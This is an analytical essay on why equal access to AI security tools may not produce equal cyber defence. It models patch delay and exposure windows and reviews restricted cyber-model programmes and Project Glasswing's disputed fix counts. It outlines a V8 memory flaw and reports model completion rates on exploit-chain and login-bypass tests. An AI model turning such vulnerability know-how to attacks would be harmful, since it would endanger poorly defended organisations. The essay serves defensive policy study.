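# Why equal access to AI need not mean equal cyber defence

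## Access, adoption, deployment and parity

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computers and networks, and limiting the damage when they get in. Much of it involves finding and fixing mistakes in software before attackers use them. AI models are now very good at finding such mistakes, and they can help attackers as well as defenders. One reassuring view is that defence will keep up with attack if everyone gets the same AI tools on the same day.

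There is some reason to expect equal access to AI to produce equal cyber defence. Attackers and defenders search a program for flaws in much the same way, so a model that speeds up an attacker's search ought to speed up a defender's too. A company can also search its own program before releasing it. Members of Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations a restricted model, already do this, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers cannot use a flaw that the company removes before release, however good their model is. If companies keep removing flaws this way, software should become steadily harder to break into. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

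Searching for software flaws with AI does not by itself protect a system. According to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, AI can compress many of an attacker's tasks into fewer steps and less time, but checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing fixes are harder to speed up. This is because they often need several teams to work together and because a careless change can do harm of its own. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term, but think AI may put defenders in the stronger position over the longer term if investment and coordination continue.

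### Flaws, fixes and their numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break in. A programmer may find a vulnerability without seeing any way to exploit it. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability.

Most public vulnerabilities get a number in a shared register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that software makers, security firms and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. A flaw can have a CVE number even if no attacker ever uses it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore keeps a separate Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists the vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

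OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) follows one flaw from discovery to repair. OpenAI set its GPT-5.6-Cyber model to work on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and the model found a flaw now numbered CVE-2026-15903. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly treat the position as inside the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. An attacker would generally need a second vulnerability to get out of the sealed area in which V8 keeps such programs, and the model found one of those too. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw.

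An attacker with a comparable model might have found the same two flaws, but defenders found them first, as the reassuring view predicts. However, Google's fix protects a computer only once that computer is running the corrected version of Chrome.

### A clinic and a software company buy the same tool

In a hypothetical example, a clinic and a software company subscribe to the same AI security tool on the same day at the same price. The clinic has a dozen staff, none of whom work in security, and a contractor who comes on Thursdays. It has nine computers, a booking system, a patient-records program rented from a supplier, and an ultrasound machine that runs an old operating system. The software company has thousands of engineers, a security team and an up-to-date list of every server it runs.

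Both now have access, meaning they can obtain and use the tool. Access can come through purchase, free download or admission to a restricted programme. It is the easiest thing to equalise, because a supplier can grant it to everyone at once.

Adoption is an organisation's decision to use a tool or measure, and its first regular use of it. The software company adopts the tool by Wednesday because it employs people to try such things. The clinic's login details sit in the practice manager's inbox. Adoption takes work even when an organisation is willing. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organisations joining OpenAI's restricted cyber programme, begins with an intake form, a check of the business's identity and a decision on eligibility. After approval, an administrator must switch on the special settings, which are off by default. The organisation must also name someone to run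 the first task and someone to review it, and the clinic would struggle to fill either role.

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure use, so they can't distinguish people who lack access from people who have access but don't use AI.

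A measure is deployed when it is working on all the systems it is meant to protect. The patch is the most important measure here, and the AI tool is only a means to it. If a clinic installs a patch on eight of its nine computers, it has adopted the patch but not deployed it, and an intruder can still get in through the ninth.

A more basic difficulty is that the clinic also owns no code. The scanner described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) searches the customer's own code. The software company can scan everything its engineers have written, but the clinic cannot scan its records program because the supplier holds the source code. For most of its software, the clinic therefore benefits from AI flaw-finding only if a supplier finds the flaw and releases a patch, and the clinic installs it.

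Defensive parity exists when defenders' protection keeps pace with attackers' improvement, so that no group of defenders becomes more exposed than before. Under parity, a clinic can remain less secure than a software company, but its protection has to improve when attackers do. A clinic that patches as fast in 2027 as it did in 2025 is more exposed if attackers have become quicker. A rise in average protection does not establish parity, because large improvements at a software company could raise the average while clinics became more exposed.

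### From a flaw to a protected machine

Eight steps lie between having the tool and having the protection:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Write the fix.
3. Release the fix, so that users can get it.
4. Learn that it applies, which means knowing that the organisation runs the affected software, and where.
5. Decide whether and when to install it.
6. Test it, in case it breaks something the organisation depends on.
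7. Install it everywhere it is needed.
8. Confirm that it works and that no machine is missing.

When an organisation buys its software, the supplier normally finds the flaw, writes the fix and releases it, and the customer does the remaining steps. A company that runs its own code on its own servers does all eight steps itself.

AI tools of late 2026 find flaws and write fixes. Anthropic's scanner returns each finding with the type of flaw, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Anthropic says a person must review and approve every patch before it is applied. The tools can also help an organisation learn whether a fix applies to it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a test in which someone requested an exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined, but offered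 to write a scanner for affected versions and rules for spotting attacks in a system's logs. That offer is useful to a defender with no special permissions. OpenAI also lists patch validation, which is part of testing and confirming a fix, among the tasks its models do for vetted defenders.

AI tools cannot supply the knowledge and authority that exist only inside the organisation. A model can compare a security notice with a list of the clinic's machines in seconds, but only if there is a list, and it may miss an ultrasound machine that nobody remembered to include. The cycle of work in *Daybreak*, OpenAI's description of its cyber products, begins with an inventory, before any search for flaws. Testing a fix requires a spare copy of the booking system or an evening when it can be down, and someone who knows that the prescription printer depends on an old piece of software. Installing the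 fix requires administrator passwords and sometimes the supplier's consent. Someone must also have the authority to take the booking system offline on a working day, and be accountable if it does not come back.

Little of this reflects a limit on the models' intelligence. An AI agent with administrator rights could probably install and check patches on the clinic's ordinary computers. But somebody at the clinic has to grant those rights, and the agent cannot make that decision about trust and liability for the clinic. OpenAI advises customers to keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs. Even at the software makers, the main delay now comes after flaws are found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a researcher's count of 217 fixes among 5,276 validated flaws on Project Glasswing's public list.

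### Who can use which models in late 2026

Access is unequal, though much wider than in the spring. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but organisations must apply to use it. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's general models also come with standard safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, customers can use the general models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through alerts without applying.

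The restricted programmes started small. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations maintain software that others rely on. In August Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend the project to more of those who protect critical infrastructure. The Cyber Verification Program now provides a broader route to access and has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has become Daybreak, which has a Blue and a Red tier. The table shows the programmes as they stood in late November and early December 2026.

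| Route | Who may use it | Cyber work it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Code review, patching of known flaws, sorting of alerts |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of suspected flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Verified organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
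| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Verified organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Sorting of vulnerabilities, code review, patch validation, with fewer refusals on some models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, with GPT-5.6 Cyber |
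| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware to run them | Whatever the model can do |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos 5.2, and the company aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. An independent researcher can therefore apply for a kind of model that only about 50 partners had in April. OpenAI restricts its newest models more tightly. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red users get fewer refusals on the GPT-6.2 models. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands.

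The tiers differ mainly in which requests a model will carry out. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. This gap concerns breaking into systems, so it would hardly affect a clinic that wants to know which of its computers need a patch.

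The entry conditions for Defense Access are sensible, but they favour organisations that are already well run. An applicant must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password) and replaces its API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be accepted. The clinic cannot easily rely on its contractor's access instead. Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. OpenAI forbids firms from using Daybreak access for customers and refers them to a partner programme. Governments can also block access. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026 under US export controls, and updates on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that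 a set of US organisations regained access after the government approved it.

Attackers can get capable AI without anyone's approval by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run. The best of these are some months behind the leading commercial models, and once they are released, their makers can neither vet users nor recall copies. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. An attacker in late 2026 can therefore have a slightly older model that refuses little, while a clinic can have a newer one that rarely refuses the work it needs. This difference does not seem to give either a decisive advantage.

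### Granting equal access

If these differences disappeared, the clinic, the software company and the attacker would all receive the strongest model at the same time and on the same terms. This is not the case, but the hypothetical separates the effects of access from the effects of what follows it. The clinic would no longer face vetting or a wait. Attackers would gain what the restricted programmes withhold, and Glasswing's partners would lose their head start. Giving defenders earlier access, as some propose, would therefore be better for them than equal access. If the clinic became more exposed even on equal terms, the cause would have to lie in the steps that follow access, and handing out more subscriptions would not remove it.

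## How delay makes equal tools protect unequally

Suppose two firms and their attackers all get the same AI tool on the same day. The tool saves each firm some time in patching and saves the attackers some time in preparing an attack. If the attackers save more time than a firm does, that firm can be more exposed than before, even though it patches faster.

### Delay and the exposure window

An organisation's delay, D, is the number of days between the supplier releasing a patch and the organisation installing it. It is the total time taken by five stages: noticing that the patch exists and applies to its systems, deciding to install it, testing it, waiting for a maintenance window (an agreed time when systems may go offline), and installing it.

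An AI tool usually speeds up some of these stages and not others. If it makes a share p of the delay s times faster, the new delay is

D′ = D(1 − p + p/s).

The share 1 − p takes as long as before, and the share p takes 1/s of its old time. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. However large s becomes, D′ cannot fall below D(1 − p), the time taken by the part that does not speed up. A tool that does 30% of the work instantly therefore leaves 70% of the delay.

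Attackers need time as well. If a working exploit appears X days after the patch, the exposure window is

max(0, D − X).

If an organisation takes D days to patch a flaw and an exploit appears after X days, it is exposed for D − X days, or zero if it patches before the exploit appears. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses the same formula and counts days from the flaw's discovery. It represents AI's help to attackers by dividing X by some number.

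If AI cut the defender's time, D, and the attackers' time, X, by the same factor, the window would shrink by that factor too. When both sides get faster, the window can widen only if the attackers' time falls by a larger proportion than the defender's. This could easily happen if AI speeds up most of what attackers do but only a few of the defender's stages.

### Two firms with the same tool

Firm A patches in 7 days and firm B in 50. Both start using AI, which makes noticing and testing ten times faster. Attackers use it too, and their time to exploit falls from 30 days to 5. The table gives every stage in days, and all its numbers are invented.

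| Stage | A before AI | A with AI | B before AI | B with AI | B with AI, without the decision and the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Test | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Install | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total delay, D | 7 | 4.3 | 50 | 36.5 | 11.5 |
| Attackers' time to exploit, X | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
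| Exposure window | 0 | 0 | 20 | 31.5 | 6.5 |

Noticing and testing take 3 of firm A's 7 days, so p is 3/7 and the formula gives a new delay of 4.3 days. At firm B they take 15 of the 50 days, so p is 0.3 and the new delay is 36.5 days.

Firm A's exposure stays at zero, though at its old pace it would now be exposed for 2 days. Firm B saves 13.5 days, five times as many as firm A, but the attackers save 25, so firm B's exposure window grows from 20 days to 31.5. A better version of the same tool would hardly help. Even if AI noticed and tested every patch instantly, firm B would still take 35 days and have a window of 30.

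Firm B gains far more by also removing the 10-day decision and the 15-day wait. Its delay then falls to 11.5 days and its exposure window to 6.5 days. It might do this with a standing rule that security patches go in without a meeting, and a spare server that takes over while the main one restarts. To close the window, it would also have to cut installation from 10 days to 3.5.

The example shows that a firm can end up worse off in this way, but not how often firms do. Firm B would have been better off if attackers had still needed more than 16.5 days, or if AI had made all five of its stages six times faster, as it did the attackers' work. That second change would have cut its window to about 3.3 days.

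In one experiment, defenders had almost nothing to wait for. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other in 23 hacking contests of 15 minutes each. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had the administrator's password from the start, so they didn't have to wait for approval or a maintenance window.

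Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping the machine's services fully available, and to 15.2% when it required keeping every intruder out as well. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence on these stricter measures. The study had only 46 team results and used a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence that the two sides were equal. But it does not suggest that attackers gain an automatic advantage when both sides can act at once. In more than half of the cases where an agent patched something, the services did not stay fully available, which gives firm B a decent reason for testing.

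### One fast attacker and many defenders

Some attackers are much faster than others, although the discussion so far has used a single time to exploit for all of them. The fastest matter most. Suppose that 99 criminal groups need 30 days to produce an exploit and one group needs 5. The average is nearly 30 days. But if the fast group attacks widely, or sells its exploit to the other 99, every firm with the flaw has about 5 days to patch. A fast defender helps other defenders much less than a fast attacker can help other attackers. If one firm in a hundred patches in 4.3 days, the other 99 are as exposed as before.

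Slow adoption of AI therefore affects attackers and defenders differently. Defenders get little relief if most attackers are slow to adopt it, because one quick group can supply the rest. Defenders can also share a great deal, including the discovery of a flaw and the patch itself, but each slow defender remains exposed until it installs the patch on its own servers.

The WannaCry attack of 2017, described in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), shows how widely one exploit can spread. The US National Security Agency had known for years of EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Hackers obtained and leaked it, so the WannaCry attackers did not need to discover the flaw themselves. Microsoft released a patch about a month before a working demonstration of the exploit became public, and about two months before attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that encrypted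 a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread itself to other machines. The attack, which investigators attributed to North Korea, hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though it earned only about $250,000 in ransom. Organisations that had installed the patch in those two months were immune, but each had to install it on its own machines.

Cost may also favour attackers. According to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from an American security think tank, the strongest AI capabilities take more and more computing power to run. A defender may not be able to afford them for all its systems, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. Attackers also lose less when a model makes a mistake, especially if they do not mind collateral damage.

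The asymmetry weakens when attackers are short of labour. Even during an exposure window, someone has to choose the target, get in and find something worth stealing. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers, rather than of vulnerable firms, has limited the number of attacks. Well-paid software jobs draw away people with the right skills, and the risk of arrest deters others. CNAS estimates that sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. A badly defended firm could therefore go for years without being attacked because no attacker had time to target it.

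More invented numbers illustrate how much this protection matters. Suppose attackers would reach an exposed firm about once in 1,000 days. The chance of a break-in during a window of E days is then 1 − e^(−E/1000), which is about 2% for firm B's original 20 days and 3% for its later 31.5 days. If AI lets attackers work through ten times as many firms, the chance during a 31.5-day window rises to 27%. Even after firm B's reforms cut the window to 6.5 days, the chance is about 6%, three times the firm's original risk. A shorter exposure window is therefore not enough for defensive parity if attacks become much more frequent.

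Murphy and Stone expect AI to increase the number of attacks for roughly these reasons. An attacker can hand the running of an attack to a model, untrained people can get a model to guide them, and attacks run by AI show fewer of the personal habits that investigators use to identify a culprit. Their conclusion is most worrying for organisations that have relied on being too obscure to attack.

A supplier can also reverse the asymmetry by patching for everyone. If a clinic's records program runs on the supplier's own servers, every customer is protected as soon as the supplier installs the patch, so one fast defender protects thousands of slow ones. A chain of suppliers can instead lengthen the delay. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The fix was simple, and many servers got it quickly. But makers of industrial control systems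 and network firewalls had built OpenSSL into their products, and their customers had to wait while each maker added the new version, then rebuilt, tested and released its own software. This took weeks, according to Murphy and Stone, and it never happened where the maker had gone out of business. In such cases, any delay by the customer in installing the update adds to the supplier's delay.

### Why more investment might eventually favour defence

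The best-known theoretical argument for optimism starts from the search for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more in software, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model counts zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Let a system contain N vulnerabilities, and let a and d be the effort that the attacker and the defender put into looking for them, in units that each find one vulnerability on average. The attacker can then expect to hold

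min(N, a) × (N − min(N, d)) / N

zero days. The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular one.

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a system with 10 vulnerabilities. With one unit of effort each, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. This peaks at 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 1.6 with eight and zero with ten, because by then the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. Adding troops to both sides helps the attacker while the defender's line has gaps, but stops helping once the defender has enough troops to fill them.

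Better search tools act like extra effort on both sides. On this argument, AI should help attackers for a while and then, if it becomes good enough, help defenders. The argument doesn't require defenders to have better tools than attackers, so it supports the hope that equal access will be enough.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the attacker's discoveries are uncorrelated with the defender's, that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities during the period, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested adjustments to these assumptions and concluded that reasonable ones preserve the basic pattern. Correlated discoveries favour the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. This could matter a good deal under equal access, because two parties using the same AI model may well find the same flaws. New code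 is more of a threat to the result, because the defender reaches the favourable end of the curve only by finding most flaws, and doing so faster than programmers add new ones. The model also covers a single round of investment, so it cannot represent one side acting while the other is still preparing.

The model is a poor guide to firm B because it treats everyone with an interest in patching as one defender and has no installation step. Once any defender finds a flaw, the flaw stops counting. A supplier that finds and fixes every flaw in its product therefore wins in the model, even if firm B has installed none of the fixes.

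The shift towards defence also requires defenders to keep investing. If the defender's effort stays at one unit while the attacker's rises to ten, the attacker expects nine zero days out of ten, and that number never starts to fall. Murphy and Stone make this objection on behalf of what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. Reasoning about the balance of attack and defence, they argue, assumes that defenders feel the risk and can invest in time to meet it, but many firms meet neither condition.

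It is easy to add installation to the formula. Let q be the share of the defenders' discoveries for which a given organisation has the patch in place before an attack. If both sides make the same effort x, up to a maximum of N, the attacker can expect to find

x(1 − qx/N)

vulnerabilities that still work against that organisation. With q equal to 1 this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. With a smaller q the peak moves to x = N/(2q), so the turn in the defender's favour comes later. If q is one half or less, it does not come at all. In the system with 10 flaws, an organisation that installs half of the patches in time faces 3.75 usable flaws when both sides spend five units, and 5 when both spend ten. More investment in finding flaws then helps the attacker all the way up. This extension is crude, and it probably flatters the defender, because it ignores the help that a published patch gives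 to attackers looking for the flaw. But it does show that the optimistic result depends on installation as much as on discovery.

### Which work AI can compress

The outcome of the delay model depends mostly on p, the share of each side's work that can be sped up. The National Academies consider attack work easier to speed up than defence work, which implies that p is larger for attackers. They include social engineering (tricking people into giving access), finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits in the attack work that is easier to speed up. An attacker can throw away a faulty exploit and try another, whereas a firm that installs a faulty patch may stop its own business.

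This is expert judgement, not a measurement. The consultation makes no formal findings or recommendations, and the National Academies say there is no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems perform cyber tasks or track their improvement. The judgement is still plausible, because it describes a problem of coordination inside organisations, which a better model does not automatically solve.

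The National Academies are more hopeful about the long run. Many organisations now check their security from time to time and act on what they find. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously checks how systems are set up, finds and patches flaws, proves mathematically that programs behave as they should, and detects and responds to intruders. All these activities would draw on one up-to-date picture of the organisation's systems. Defenders might then have a lasting advantage, because they can see their whole network and attackers cannot easily get the same view.

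In the worked example, such a system would shorten the decision and the wait as well as noticing and testing, so p would approach 1. But firm B would first need a complete picture of its own systems and a willingness to let software change them. Paul England, who co-wrote the consultation, says in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) that the central task is to shorten the interval between the dangerous near term and the better long term. Nadya Bliss, another co-author, citing the lesson of the early internet, says security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change. If she is right, the interval could be short for firm A and very long for firm B.

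### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that the patch comes before the exploit. Some attacks begin before any patch exists, and then X is negative. If attackers start 10 days before the patch's release, firm A is exposed for 14.3 days and firm B for 46.5. Fast patching still helps firm A, but it no longer keeps the firm safe, and neither firm can shorten the first 10 days by patching.

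A single figure for D also hides differences between machines, and the longest delay can matter most. Equifax, an American company that keeps consumers' credit records, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software for building web applications. Murphy and Stone recount that the company circulated the warning widely, started patching immediately and finished within days. But it had missed one web application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down on 30 July.

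D is not fixed either, because the same staff must install every patch. Suppose firm B can install 20 patches a month but 30 arrive. After a year, 120 patches are waiting, so a new patch at the back of the queue waits six months. Faghani models this kind of overload and adds that it makes an organisation worse at setting priorities, so that dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. AI that finds flaws faster can therefore lengthen the delay at an organisation already at its limit.

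*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue, which each one leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. In the paper's example, five vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times faster, the number exploited per unit of time also rises fourfold, to 8.24. If the defenders go without AI, it rises to 13.23.

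About 41% of arriving flaws end in an exploit both before AI and when both sides have it, compared with 66% when only attackers do. Equal acceleration therefore does not change the odds that a given flaw is exploited. The harm comes from the assumption that there are four times as many flaws. That assumption is reasonable while AI is uncovering a large stock of old mistakes, but less clearly so for later years, when the stock may have run down.

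In the model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), successful attacks can attract further attackers, and the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of vulnerabilities and effective patching. Improving one cannot make up indefinitely for a failure in the other, so finding vulnerabilities faster does not keep the total finite if attacker activity outgrows patching.

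Finally, patching is only one form of defence, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a software vulnerability. An organisation that cannot patch a machine may be able to switch off the faulty feature, watch for intruders, or use segmentation, which divides a network so that someone who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the rest. Faghani simulated segmentation in a network of 260 systems where AI had made the discovery of flaws eight times faster. On a scale where higher means more damage, risk was 0.83 with segmentation alone, 0.66 with doubled repair capacity alone and 0.62 with both. The paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can do more than faster repair in networks of this type, but in these results doubled repair capacity left risk lower than segmentation did. The results also depend on the settings chosen for the simulation, so they are a better guide to how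 these measures work than to what a real firm should buy first.

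## From a discovered flaw to a released fix

The delay model measures delay from the moment a supplier releases a patch. Before that, somebody has to turn a report of a flaw into a patch, and AI now produces reports faster than many software makers can deal with them. The shortage of people to do this work is probably worst in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Its maintainers, who review changes and release new versions, are often volunteers.

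### What maintainers do with a report

Maintainers first check that the flaw is real, usually by running a reproducer (a file or short program that triggers it), and that nobody has already reported or fixed it. Then they judge how severe it is and whether it is a vulnerability. A program that crashes when its owner enters a nonsensical setting has a bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it. The maintainers write a fix, test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and look for the same mistake in nearby code. Finally, they release a new version and, for a vulnerability, publish an advisory listing the affected versions.

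AI has made the first check of a reported flaw much easier. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away.

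Judging severity is still slow. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of people use. According to his *ignore the slop* (2026), made-up AI reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and curl now has the harder problem of handling many accurate ones. It received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI and each hundreds of lines long. The models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg adds that human reporters are too.

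On 5 November curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends AI findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Eleven of the bugs still needed attention on 18 November.

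Only 11% of these 45 reports described a vulnerability, but 41 identified something wrong with the code. curl had also just raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of them as vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

An early test of the scanner gave a much better result. Professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The two results are compatible because the testers looked at the most serious findings, whereas curl got a batch of minor ones in code that people and AI tools had already searched heavily.

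AI can still find important flaws in such code. Stenberg joined the scanner programme because Anthropic had recently reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used their own AI tools to find flaws that became 35 CVEs, more than any other group has found in curl. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) gives much of the credit to the skilled people behind the tools, who also contributed dozens of changes to curl's code.

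Even welcome reports take time away from other work. By mid-November curl had 18 CVEs pending for its next release, and Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026 describes a struggle to find time to develop the program. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and says the service is meant for projects that keep up with verified, serious reports. The scanner is free, but a project needs people with time to handle the reports to benefit from it.

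### Project Glasswing's disputed record

Project Glasswing's partners search their own products, while Anthropic searches open-source software. VulnCheck, a security firm that has followed the results since April, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had made 37,966 findings by 2 November. Of these, 7,349 were public and 217, or less than 0.6%, were marked fixed.

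These numbers measure different things. The table lists the main figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), with VulnCheck's count of fixes in the last row. The definitions come from the dashboard and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Category | Number on 2 November 2026 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any checking |
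| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that maintainers of 680 projects received, 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Findings to which maintainers responded |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers have since released a fix |
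| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Entries for findings that Anthropic has reported or planned to report, including duplicates and withdrawn ones |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 217 | Entries with the status "fixed" |

The findings in VulnCheck's total are therefore candidates, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of them. The security firms had reviewed about 17% and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious.

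Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, which answers VulnCheck's question of how the rate can be so high when the ledger contains so many of them. The rate measures how often Claude points to a real flaw, but a maintainer needs to know more than that. Severity ratings are less reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings in the ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. When about nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, the ratings give a maintainer little help in choosing where to start.

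The word "public" is also misleading, because for most of the ledger's 7,349 entries an outsider still cannot tell which software has the flaw. Each entry begins as a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but anyone can later check that Anthropic has not altered the details. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

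VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger has 217 fixed entries, 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Removing the duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 entries. Anthropic sent most of its reports without independent review, so Poireault goes too far in describing these entries as validated.

In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The large number of duplicates therefore reflects poor sorting by Anthropic more than discoveries by outsiders. Patrick Garrity, who does VulnCheck's counting, instead attributes them to slow reporting, which gives other people time to find the same flaws.

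Different teams do sometimes find the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Overlapping discoveries help the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but these cases are too few to estimate how often an attacker and a defender would find the same flaw.

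The most important disagreement is over how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic's figure is 629, nearly three times VulnCheck's 217. Between early September and 2 November, the dashboard's number rose by 208, while the number marked fixed in the ledger rose by 15. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work. A CVE does not prove that a fix exists, but if only 217 flaws had been fixed, more than half of those CVEs would lack a fix, which would be odd.

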